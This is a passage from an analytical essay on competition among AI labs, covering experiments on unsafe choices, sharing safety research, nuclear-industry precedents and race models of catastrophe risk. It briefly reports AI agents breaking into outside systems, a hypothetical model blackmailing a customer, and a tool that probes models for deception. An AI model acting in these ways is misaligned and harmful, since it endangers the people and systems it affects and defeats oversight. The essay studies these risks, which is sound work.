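This design excludes both other failures, because a setback hurts only the winner and players have no safety methods to copy. The contest can still make unsafe development attractive. If both players chose safe development in all nine rounds of a race, each would finish with 59 points. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would win the whole prize and have an expected score of about 99, even in the group with the highest risk. Nearly all of the gain would come from the other player's half of the prize.

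Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. Unsafe development made up about 56% of choices in both groups, and 64% in a 10% group they added later. People therefore took many risks even when they could lose almost everything they had won. Their willingness to gamble, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices.

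After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to each other. In one of their regressions, which estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players could have been afraid of losing, but they might also have been retaliating or copying what seemed to work.

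The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is much weaker. It applies to rounds after both players had chosen safely. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm the result.

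The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot measure how much of the unsafe behaviour the contest caused. Some players may have wanted only the extra points in each round. The experiment does not show how people behave when their haste endangers others. They might take more care out of concern for those people, or less because they would bear only part of the loss. A new version could separate the effect of the contest from that of the catastrophe externality by having some people play alone and, in other groups, making a setback cost the rival or a bystander money too.

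## Does sharing safety knowledge make rivals safer or faster?

A lab that has found a safety method can publish it at little extra cost, but whether it gains from publishing depends on how much a rival's accident would hurt it. In the example at the start, a lab turned down a $150 million method that would have saved the lab $100 million in damages and each of its four rivals the same amount. Suppose an accident at a rival would also cost this lab $125 billion, an eighth of the loss from an accident of its own, because customers would leave or governments would restrict every lab. Making all four rivals safer would then be worth another $50 million to the lab, so it would break even by funding the method and sharing it. If more than an eighth of the loss spread to it, the lab would gain by paying for the research and giving the results away.

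Losses that spread can thus offset the knowledge spillover, and in the worked model's shared-loss case they offset it completely. This depends on rivals using the method to become safer. If a rival used it to release a more dangerous model sooner, the lab could end up worse off than if it had kept the method secret.

### Why labs might share safety work but not capability work

One informal argument is that labs will share safety research and keep capability research private, because customers react differently to the two kinds of failure. If ChatGPT can't fix a company's software and Claude can, Anthropic can easily demonstrate this and win the customer. If ChatGPT tried to blackmail the customer, Anthropic would struggle to prove that Claude never would, because such failures are rare in any model. The customer might give up on AI altogether, which would hurt Anthropic too, and in the worst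 case a catastrophe would leave no lab with any customers.

Under this argument, labs still spend too little on safety because each lab's research also benefits its competitors by making the market healthier. Generous sharing would therefore not show that labs do enough safety research.

The argument fits some safety work better than others. Much everyday safety work teaches models which requests to refuse. Customers notice at once when a model refuses a harmless request, and a lab can easily show that its own model does not. Better refusals therefore win customers, as better capabilities do, so a lab has a reason to keep them to itself. In the example above, the lab gained $50 million from making its rivals safer. If the method also helped those rivals take $60 million of its business, the lab would do better not to share it.

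A lab's incentive to share safety knowledge also depends on whom customers blame for an accident. If they blamed only the lab responsible, its rivals would gain its business and have no commercial reason to help prevent the next accident.

### Whether one accident hurts a whole industry

The best-studied case is nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant, and the health effects were negligible. According to ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, the accident did the most damage to public confidence. Tighter regulation then raised the cost of running nuclear plants everywhere, and many utilities dropped their plans for new ones.

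After the Three Mile Island accident, American utility shares fell by more than general market movements would explain, and companies with large nuclear commitments lost the most, according to *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983), as summarised in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012). Hill and Schneeweis, whose study is also covered in that review, found significant losses only among nuclear utilities. Lenders also began to demand higher returns on the bonds of all American electric utilities, especially those with reactors.

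Researchers disagree about whether the losses spread. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident* finds that the unusual losses disappear after correcting for a change in how closely utility shares followed the market and for links between successive returns. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* goes further and calls a nuclear accident a "firm specific phenomenon". But that conclusion is about investors who hold many kinds of shares, for whom losses at a few utilities matter little, so it is compatible with a real loss at every company that owned a reactor.

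Later accidents suggest that losses spread to other companies mainly through politics. After an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima plant in March 2011, a worldwide index of nuclear companies fell by 7.7% on the first trading day and 5.4% on the second. Ferstl and colleagues found unusual losses at nuclear utilities in Japan, Germany and France, but could not confirm any in the United States. Germany's government announced within three days of the earthquake that it would reconsider nuclear power. American utilities were just as exposed to general fears about reactors, but their investors apparently did not expect new rules.

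But the corresponding index of clean-energy companies rose by more than 4% on each of the same two days. Investors also distinguished between nuclear companies. Aktar studied American utilities after Chernobyl and found larger losses at those already in trouble with the regulator. Labs with unusually good safety records might therefore lose less from a rival's accident, or even gain from it. These labs probably know the most about safety, but they may have the least reason to share what they know.

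The break-ins of 2026 are a poor test of whether losses spread between AI labs, because the two most valuable labs were both at fault. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Investors did not obviously lose confidence in the industry, since Anthropic went public four months later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, though it might have been worth more without the incidents.

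Governments did treat labs as a group. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, opened an inquiry into several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry was reportedly under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. In September, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits all six to safety controls and outside audits. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Even if the break-ins prompted the accord, it probably placed little burden on the other companies.

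### How the nuclear industry policed itself

American utilities responded to Three Mile Island by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. In a transcript held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an INPO leader recalls that by that spring many in the industry wanted a way to "help each other focus on safety". They also hoped to avoid stricter government regulation. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), an industry executive named Morris said the reason for sharing safety practices was that "we sink or swim together".

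Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the result as a surprising success of self-regulation. INPO inspects plants, accredits training, studies mishaps and circulates the lessons. It also pressures companies that do badly. It grades every plant, and the chief executives heard the best and worst results in front of their peers at an annual meeting. When the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted, INPO appealed to their superiors and got them replaced. A lab that only posts its methods online has no such power over a rival that ignores them.

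Companies shared much more with each other than with the public. INPO kept its assessments confidential so that plant staff would speak freely, and defended this in a nine-year court case that ended in 1993. Its inspections missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from that of government inspectors, who tightened their own supervision over the same years.

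AI labs may have less reason to cooperate than utilities did, because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers. In 1979, most American utilities sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories. A utility in Georgia could share what it knew about reactor safety with one in Ohio without losing customers to it.

### What labs share and what they withhold

Even so, rival labs share safety work. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

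Labs have also released tools. Anthropic's Petri, published in October 2025, uses an AI agent to question another model in many simulated situations and look for deception or other bad behaviour. In the same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against safety rules the user writes. Anyone can download both tools, including developers who have published nothing in return.

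Other exchanges are private. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell how much useful information the members have shared. The companies that signed the 2026 accord promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Gan points out that they do not have to publish the results of their audits.

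Labs rarely document what they withhold, but OpenAI did when it released its o1 model in September 2024. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Outside researchers could have searched the raw reasoning for signs of deception, but rivals could have trained their own models on it.

This record roughly fits the prediction that labs share safety work more readily than capability work, but it doesn't show that they do so because they fear a rival's accident. Publishing also helps a lab recruit researchers, impress regulators and get its methods accepted as the industry standard.

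The joint tests also weaken the argument's main premise, that differences in safety are hard to demonstrate, because they showed customers such differences between two companies' models. As these tests improve, customers will find it easier to switch from an unsafe lab to a safer one instead of giving up on AI. Labs would then have more reason to make their own models safe and less reason to help competitors do the same.

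### When safer methods make labs faster

Safety knowledge can speed up a rival in two ways. A safety method may make models more useful, as RLHF did. It may also make development less dangerous, so the rival feels able to go faster. Economists call this second effect risk compensation, which means taking more risk because safety has become cheaper or better.

Cars are the classic example of how safety measures might encourage people to take more risks. Sam Peltzman argued in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975) that drivers responded to seat belts and other required equipment by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives saved. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws and found that greater use of belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that people drove more dangerously. AI labs may respond differently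 because, unlike drivers, they are competing to finish first.

Gan's model of three racing labs includes such a prize. Gan varies how much knowledge a month of safety research produces. The table compares the probability of catastrophe if labs kept half their compute in capability research with the probability after they adjust.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Compute labs choose for capability research | Risk after they adjust |
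|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Rivals in this model become both safer and faster, and the added safety is the larger effect. If safety research were 25% more productive, the risk would fall by 12 percentage points if labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, which cancels three of those points. Across the three higher rates in the table, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

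In the top row, where safety research is less productive than in the baseline, labs also race faster, because they learn too little from waiting a month to justify the lower chance of winning. Raising productivity from that level to the baseline would also slow them down, so it would reduce the risk by more than the better research would on its own.

Gan does not model sharing between labs, but sharing could raise their productivity. If there were three labs, and sharing let each one use an eighth of each rival's research where before it could use none, each would learn 25% faster. To sustain that gain, the labs would have to share every new finding throughout the takeoff period.

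### Why a small improvement can do harm

A single gift of knowledge would instead make labs speed up. Suppose every lab received some extra safety knowledge at the start of the takeoff period and learned at the ordinary rate afterwards. The danger at every later date would fall by the same proportion. The benefit of waiting another month would also fall by that proportion, because there would be less danger left to remove, while the prize for arriving first would stay the same.

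Gan did not run this case, but the model's formulas and published results are enough to work it out. The next table shows the size of each gift as the time a lab in the model would need to learn the same amount.

| Gift to every lab | Risk at unchanged speed | Compute labs choose for capability research | Risk after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| About one month | 72% | 75% | 77% |
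| Three months | 66% | 95% | 73% |
| One year | 39% | 95% | 45% |

The smallest gift of safety knowledge makes a catastrophe more likely. The three-month gift helps a little, but the labs lose about three-quarters of the gain by speeding up. After that, they can't move any more compute away from safety research, because the model reserves 5% for it, so most of the benefit of a larger gift remains. These figures assume a very dangerous takeoff and labs that respond exactly as modeled. But they suggest that a lab with one modest finding has less reason to share it than the usual argument implies, even if a rival's accident would ruin both labs.

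*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states rather than companies, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Two states compete to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

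Better safety can backfire. Suppose a state can deploy a weaker version of an AI system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster or a powerful version with a 16% chance, and would accept up to 10 percentage points of additional risk for the powerful version's advantages. It deploys the weaker one. If researchers reduce the powerful version's risk to 14%, the state switches to it, and the actual risk rises from 5% to 14%. The researchers would have to get the powerful version's risk below 5% before their work made anyone safer.

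In the full model, the result depends on what Stafford and colleagues call enmity, meaning how bad losing the race is compared with suffering a disaster. In one of their examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version of the technology is more than about 20% likely to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys it before one has fully mastered the technology. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it only when they are level in the race. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Lowering the risk per deployment from just above 17% to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster.

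Once both states always deploy their most powerful version, further safety improvements can only help. Bitter enemies reach that point at a higher level of danger, because they are desperate enough to take the risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between mild rivals. The result also holds with more than two states, and when a disaster mostly harms the state that caused it.

Commercial labs probably resemble mild rivals, since second place in the AI market can still be worth over a trillion dollars. They are not competing for a single decisive victory, and a company that does well with a cautious product can wait longer than a state that fears defeat.

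Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety finding until it is good enough to make the most powerful technology much less dangerous. Researchers could also make a weaker version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it instead. Both suggestions require researchers to know roughly where the threshold lies, and nobody knows this for AI. Holding back a finding also leaves rivals without a method that might have prevented an accident in the meantime.

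Sharing can also change who is ahead, because knowledge in this model makes a state both more capable and safer, as much real AI research does. If a lagging state badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning with its inferior technology, it will deploy that technology despite the danger. It becomes more careful if it catches up, so helping it would reduce the risk. But if the rivalry is milder, or the state is too far behind to have much chance, it will hold back until it catches up and then start to deploy, so helping it would increase the risk.

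One way around the problem is to ask for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares some discoveries with a laggard, which in exchange gives up the most dangerous line of research. The paper compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Offering money instead would often fail, because the laggard would expect the leader to stop paying once it was far enough ahead. A laggard that keeps receiving knowledge stays close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. The model does not include safety research, and a similar bargain between companies might violate antitrust law.

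### Publishing capability findings instead

Gan has a separate result about openness, but it concerns sharing capability findings, not safety work. If every lab published its capability findings immediately and in full, all the labs would advance together from the same point. None could get ahead by doing more research, so there would be no race for first place. Each lab would also take into account the whole danger to the industry from its own research. Work that brought the next capability level closer would do so for every lab at once, and the added danger would grow in proportion to the time saved.

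Labs would then go as slowly as they would under a common rule on speed. Publishing safety findings doesn't have this effect, because a lab that learns its rivals' safety methods can still win the prize by arriving first.

This is almost the opposite of the advice to share safety work and keep capability work secret, and it depends on very strong assumptions. A lab that published six months late, or kept its best work private, would have a lead and a reason to race for it. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without publishing their own. Labs slow down in the model because none of them can profit from being ahead, which also gives them little reason to volunteer for such a scheme.

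### Telling safer from faster

To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to watch what labs do after they receive a new safety method. Suppose one lab published a tool that cut the time needed to test a model for dangerous behaviour from eight weeks to four. Its rivals could use the four weeks they saved to run more tests or to release their models earlier.

An earlier release alone would not show that the tool had done harm, because a model released a month sooner could still be safer than the one customers would otherwise have got. Researchers would also have to compare the models' behaviour, for instance how often agents take unauthorised actions in a million ordinary tasks. They would need to run the same tests before and after the tool appeared, and keep those tests secret so that labs could not train their models to pass them. If rivals released sooner and their agents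 misbehaved less, they would have become both safer and faster. If they released sooner but their agents misbehaved at least as often as before, risk compensation would have cancelled the safety benefit.

The best test would compare labs that could use the tool with similar labs that could not, perhaps because it did not work with their models. Without that comparison, a general speeding-up of the industry could look like a response to the tool. In Gan's example, labs respond to safety research becoming 25% more productive by raising the share of compute for capability research from 50% to 61%. A shift that large should be visible in records of computing jobs, like those Dean and Larsen propose, months before anyone could count accidents.

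## What a rising number of developers does to each failure

A new lab brings another source of accidents into the industry. It also brings safety research that the other labs can copy, and competition for their customers. Four quantities change as a result, and they can move in different directions:

- the gap between the safety knowledge that labs choose to have and the amount that would be best for society
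- what each lab spends on safety research
- the knowledge each lab can use, including what it copies
- the industry's total hazard

Only the hazard measures danger to the public directly.

### From one lab to ten

The table extends the worked model of five labs to one, three and ten labs, with the same made-up inputs: a spillover rate of one half, a hazard of 5% per lab before any research and a cost of $5 billion per unit of knowledge.

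With fixed stakes, each lab has $1 trillion to lose, however many labs there are. With split stakes, the labs equally divide an industry worth $5 trillion. In both cases, a lab loses only from its own accidents. The last four rows combine split stakes with shared loss, so a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

| Case | Labs | Gap in knowledge | Spending per lab | Knowledge at each lab | Industry hazard |
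|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stakes | 1 | 4.61 | $11.5 billion | 2.30 | 0.5% |
| Fixed stakes | 3 | 5.30 | $5.8 billion | 2.30 | 1.5% |
| Fixed stakes | 5 | 5.70 | $3.8 billion | 2.30 | 2.5% |
| Fixed stakes | 10 | 6.31 | $2.1 billion | 2.30 | 5% |
| Split stakes | 1 | 3.00 | $19.6 billion | 3.91 | 0.1% |
| Split stakes | 3 | 4.79 | $7.0 billion | 2.81 | 0.9% |
| Split stakes | 5 | 5.70 | $3.8 billion | 2.30 | 2.5% |
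| Split stakes | 10 | 7.00 | $1.5 billion | 1.61 | 10% |
| Split stakes, shared loss | 1 | 3.00 | $19.6 billion | 3.91 | 0.1% |
| Split stakes, shared loss | 3 | 4.09 | $8.8 billion | 3.51 | 0.45% |
| Split stakes, shared loss | 5 | 4.61 | $5.7 billion | 3.40 | 0.83% |
| Split stakes, shared loss | 10 | 5.30 | $3.0 billion | 3.31 | 1.8% |

With fixed stakes, each lab wants 2.30 units of knowledge, whoever produces them. The more rivals it can copy, the less research it does itself, so its budget falls by more than four-fifths between one lab and ten. The gap still widens, because with ten labs one lab's findings could protect nine others, and society would want more research than before. The spillover term accounts for all of the widening, rising from 0 with one lab to 0.69 with three, 1.10 with five and 1.70 with ten. No lab becomes less safe, and the industry's hazard rises tenfold only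 because ten labs can each cause a catastrophe.

Dividing the industry's value among more labs makes both failures worse. A lab with a tenth of the value has a tenth as much to lose, so the catastrophe term grows from 3.00 to 5.30 and the spillover term from 0 to 1.70. Doubling the number of labs now quadruples the hazard, because there are twice as many labs and each is twice as dangerous. With fifty labs, each would have a stake of $100 billion, and none would buy any safety research.

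Under shared loss, spillovers benefit the public. Dividing one company into ten cuts each lab's stake to a tenth, which alone would make each lab want 2.30 fewer units of knowledge. But each lab's research also reduces the risk from nine rivals that could ruin it, which restores 1.70 of those units. If rivals could use everything a lab learned, the two effects would cancel exactly. Every lab would then have 3.91 units, whether there was one lab or a hundred, and ten labs would have a hazard of 1%. If rivals could use nothing, the hazard for ten labs would be back at 10%.

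In the shared-loss rows, knowledge falls by only 0.60, but the gap still widens by 2.30 because society's target rises as research becomes useful in more places. A growing gap can therefore mean that labs are getting worse or that better outcomes have become easier to reach.

A single lab is the safest arrangement in all three cases. This follows partly from the model's assumptions, under which the only advantage of additional labs is that they can copy one another.

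### Do new labs divide the stakes or add to them?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. New investors funded it, and by November 2026 each company was worth more than $1 trillion. The case therefore fits fixed stakes better than split ones, even though the founding looked like one lab splitting into two. But the whole industry's value grew enormously over those years, and nobody knows what OpenAI would be worth today if Anthropic did not exist.

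If stakes are fixed and loss is shared, adding labs does much less harm. Knowledge at each lab would rise from 2.30 units with one lab to 4.01 with ten, and the industry's hazard would rise only from 0.5% to 0.9%.

Newcomers also tend to be smaller than existing labs. Suppose a lab with a stake of $50 billion joins five labs with stakes of $1 trillion each, and each lab loses only from its own accidents. The newcomer does no safety research, because the first unit would cost twice what it saves. But it can copy 1.92 units from the others, and if it applies all of them, its hazard falls from 5% to about 0.7%, close to the 0.5% at each large lab. Without spillovers, its hazard would stay at 5%, twice that of the five large labs combined.

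A developer's market value may also be a poor measure of its stake if a government backs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several countries are developing general-purpose AI and that governments increasingly treat it as a strategic matter. A state that fears falling behind might support a lab through losses that would ruin a private company.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

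The worked model leaves out the race to be first, which is the main subject of the published models. An early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

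A team gets 1 if it builds a working system and 1 − e if a rival does, while every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams, or how bad losing is compared with a disaster. The disaster need not be extinction, since a complete ban on the technology could also hurt every firm equally, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

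Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cost is the added risk of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. The two balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make each one less careful, because the gain from overtaking a rival stays the same while the chance of having to live with one's own unsafe system shrinks. With e and μ both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

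Only the winner's system can cause a disaster in this model, so additional teams raise the risk only by weakening incentives, not by adding sources of danger as they do in the worked model.

The results change when teams know more. The next table applies the paper's formulas with enmity set to one half. When μ is 1, a team can make up for the lowest possible ability by giving up all safety. When μ is 5, ability matters much more than giving up safety.

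| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The exception, in the middle row, is that five teams are safer than two when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. When everyone's ability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Adding teams shrinks that lead and so increases the danger.

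Frontier labs are probably closest to the bottom row, since they test each other's released models and can follow public benchmarks, though they know less about their rivals' unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually reduces the danger and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. Their model does not include safety research that teams could learn from each other, so it does not apply to the spillover failure.

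### A fixed supply of talent and chips

The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a different reason to worry about a rising number of developers. In it, firms divide scarce resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its portion into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and does less safety work.

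In their model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms cut safety so far that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm might as well try to win.

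Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the firm that built it, but had a 20% chance of causing a disaster that cost every firm $5 trillion. The winner's expected payoff would be $800 billion minus $1 trillion, a loss of $200 billion. If nine other firms are certain to go ahead, a tenth that stays out expects to lose $1 trillion. If it joins and has a one-in-ten chance of winning, it expects to lose $920 billion. Joining is therefore worth $80 billion to it, although all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. Tan found the same logic in a race between two players, where the catastrophe also had no effect on either player's choice.

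In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous on arrival depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may use additional resources partly for safety. Giving the same resources to each firm in a crowded market could do harm.

Assuming a fixed pool of resources is reasonable over a few months, because a new lab has to hire researchers and rent chips that other labs would have used. The assumption is weaker over several years, as chipmakers build more factories, students enter the field and investors bring new money. A lab that attracts resources from outside AI doesn't force its competitors to cut their safety work, though competition might still lead them to do so.

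### New labs with their own compute

In Gan's model of racing labs, each lab has its own computing power, and a new lab takes none from the others. The table gives the results for different numbers of labs. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard by at least the hurdle. The first row follows from the formula, because a lone lab has no rivals and counts the whole hazard to the industry.

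| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Most of the increase in risk comes from adding the second lab, and most of the rise in the hurdle comes from competition for the prize. The risk is 81% with either four or five labs, but only because four labs already put as much compute into capability research as the model allows, so this result doesn't show that a fifth lab would be harmless.

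These figures depend on Gan's unusual assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If three labs become six, each lab's system is half as dangerous at that speed. Gan assumes this to isolate the effect on incentives, but it also weakens each lab's reason for caution, because slowing down removes a smaller part of the total hazard.

Gan also tries what seems a more natural assumption, that a new lab leaves the danger of existing systems unchanged. By the paper's formula, the hurdle is then 7.5% with two labs, 8.25% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. The pressure to race peaks at three labs and then eases, because a lab in a larger field has less chance of winning the prize. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. A fourth lab adds a third to the industry's hazard at any given speed,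 and the labs don't slow down enough to make up for it.

### When more rivals reduce recklessness

Polborn (2025), one of the three economists behind the fixed-pool model, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes them all more careful.

In this model each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and more likely to win a prize. But all players face the same danger threshold, and nobody knows where it is. If any player crosses it, all of them suffer the same loss.

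Polborn works through an example in which the prize is worth a tenth of that loss. If the contest is only moderately decisive, the formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If the contest is ten times as sensitive to small advantages, the chances are 42%, 32% and 21%. The chance falls with more players because each gains less from a small advantage when it has to beat nine rivals instead of one, while its own loss in a catastrophe stays the same however many rivals it has.

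These are the safest outcomes the players could sustain. In the model, the players could also always end up dropping all restraint, because a player gains nothing from caution once a rival has abandoned it. If the contest is decisive enough, dropping all restraint is the only possible outcome.

The model is closer to Gan's than the conclusions suggest. With hazard fixed per lab, the pressure from Gan's contest varies with the number of labs in exactly the same way as the pressure in Polborn's model. In both it is proportional to

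v(n − 1)/(n(n + v)),

where v is the prize divided by what a lab that does not win would lose in a catastrophe. When v is below 1, as in Polborn's example, the pressure is highest with two labs and falls from there. Gan assumes a prize three times as large as each lab's other business, so v is 3, and the peak moves to three labs. At a v of 10, it would be at four.

The remaining disagreement is about how dangers add up. In Gan's model every lab is a separate source of danger, while in Polborn's only the least restrained lab matters, so a second lab at the same level adds no danger. Polborn's assumption would be right if all labs built nearly identical systems and the only question were whether such systems are safe, but wrong if catastrophes came from mistakes particular to one lab, such as a badly secured server or a flaw in a single training run.

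Another reason for caution about Polborn's result is that it assumes the most eager player's desire for the prize stays constant as others join. The level of danger depends entirely on that player, and in reality a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually eager. If the most eager of five players valued the prize twice as highly as in the moderate example, the chance of catastrophe would be 8.5%, higher than the 6.7% for the original two.

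### Which assumptions decide the answer

New developers do more harm when the pool of resources is fixed, because speed then comes at the expense of safety work. When each lab brings its own compute, the harm depends on how the labs compete and on the number of separate sources of danger.

The division of stakes matters most for safety budgets. In the worked model, going from one lab to ten multiplies the hazard by 100 if the labs split a fixed value and lose only from their own accidents, but by less than two if each has a full stake and one lab's accident would ruin them all. Polborn's optimistic result also depends on each player's loss not shrinking as more players join. A person who would die in a catastrophe loses as much with ten labs as with two, but the owner of a tenth of the market loses less than the owner of half.

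In Gan's model, it matters whether hazard belongs to each lab or to the industry, because labs can't buy more safety and can only change their speed. In the worked model, this distinction doesn't affect the final danger. A lab under own-accident loss buys knowledge until its remaining hazard equals c/ℓ, whatever hazard it started with. For a $1 trillion stake, c/ℓ is 0.5%. If ten labs with split stakes each started at 2.5% instead of 5%, they would buy less research and still end with a combined hazard of 10%.

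The number of labs may also affect how well they can restrain one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms, so each has one rival to watch, and both can pause when they are level with each other and not too far ahead of safety. With ten labs, each would have to trust nine others, and one that kept racing could spoil the pause for the rest. Public records of computing jobs would help more with ten labs than with two.

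### The case for more labs

None of these models includes the possibility that labs might try different things, which is the main argument for having several. Richard Nelson made the general case in "Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts" (1961). When nobody knows which design will work, it can be cheaper to start several and drop the failures than to choose one at the outset.

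Suppose five labs each try a different approach to detecting deception in AI systems, and each approach has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 83%, compared with 30% if all five try the same approach. This argument for trying different approaches applies best to exploratory research, and it requires that the successful lab share its method and that the method work on other labs' systems.

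One large lab could also run five projects, but when the labs are separate, different people choose the projects, so one research director's mistaken view can't close off a whole line of work. However, today's leading labs build on much the same technology and often hire from one another, so a sixth lab might add little variety.

In the worked model, variety would have to make further knowledge cheaper to help. Giving labs some free knowledge would not be enough, because under own-accident loss they would cut their own research by the same amount. When an industry with split stakes grows from three labs to five, the cost of a unit of knowledge would have to fall from $5 billion to $1.8 billion to cancel the added hazard, or to $2.7 billion under shared loss. A breakthrough might lower the cost that much, but a steady flow of small improvements probably would not.

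Different technologies also fail in different ways, which has drawbacks as well as benefits. If ten labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If they all use the same design and would all fail together, the chance is 1%. So if a single lab could cause a disaster the world could not recover from, similar systems would be safer by this measure, provided the shared design was no more dangerous than the separate ones.

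But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more closely correlated. They also find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. Spillovers can therefore limit the number of labs as well as the research each one does, and too few firms may end up experimenting.

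Competition more clearly helps with everyday faults. In Tsoy's model of businesses that build on one company's language model, when two businesses sell moderately similar products, one that cuts its own costs gains 1.3 times as much as the industry as a whole. With ten businesses, it gains 4 times as much, because most of its gain comes from sales taken from competitors. But each of the ten also sells less, so the same improvement is worth less than half as much to it as it would be with two. Here too, each business can spend less as competitors are added and still spend more than would maximise the industry's profit.

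Rival labs can also check each other's work. They have the expertise and computing power to test a frontier model, and a commercial reason to look for its faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and published the results. With several labs to compare, a regulator can also tell whether one lab's rate of dangerous incidents is unusually high, much as the nuclear industry's institute could grade each plant against the others.

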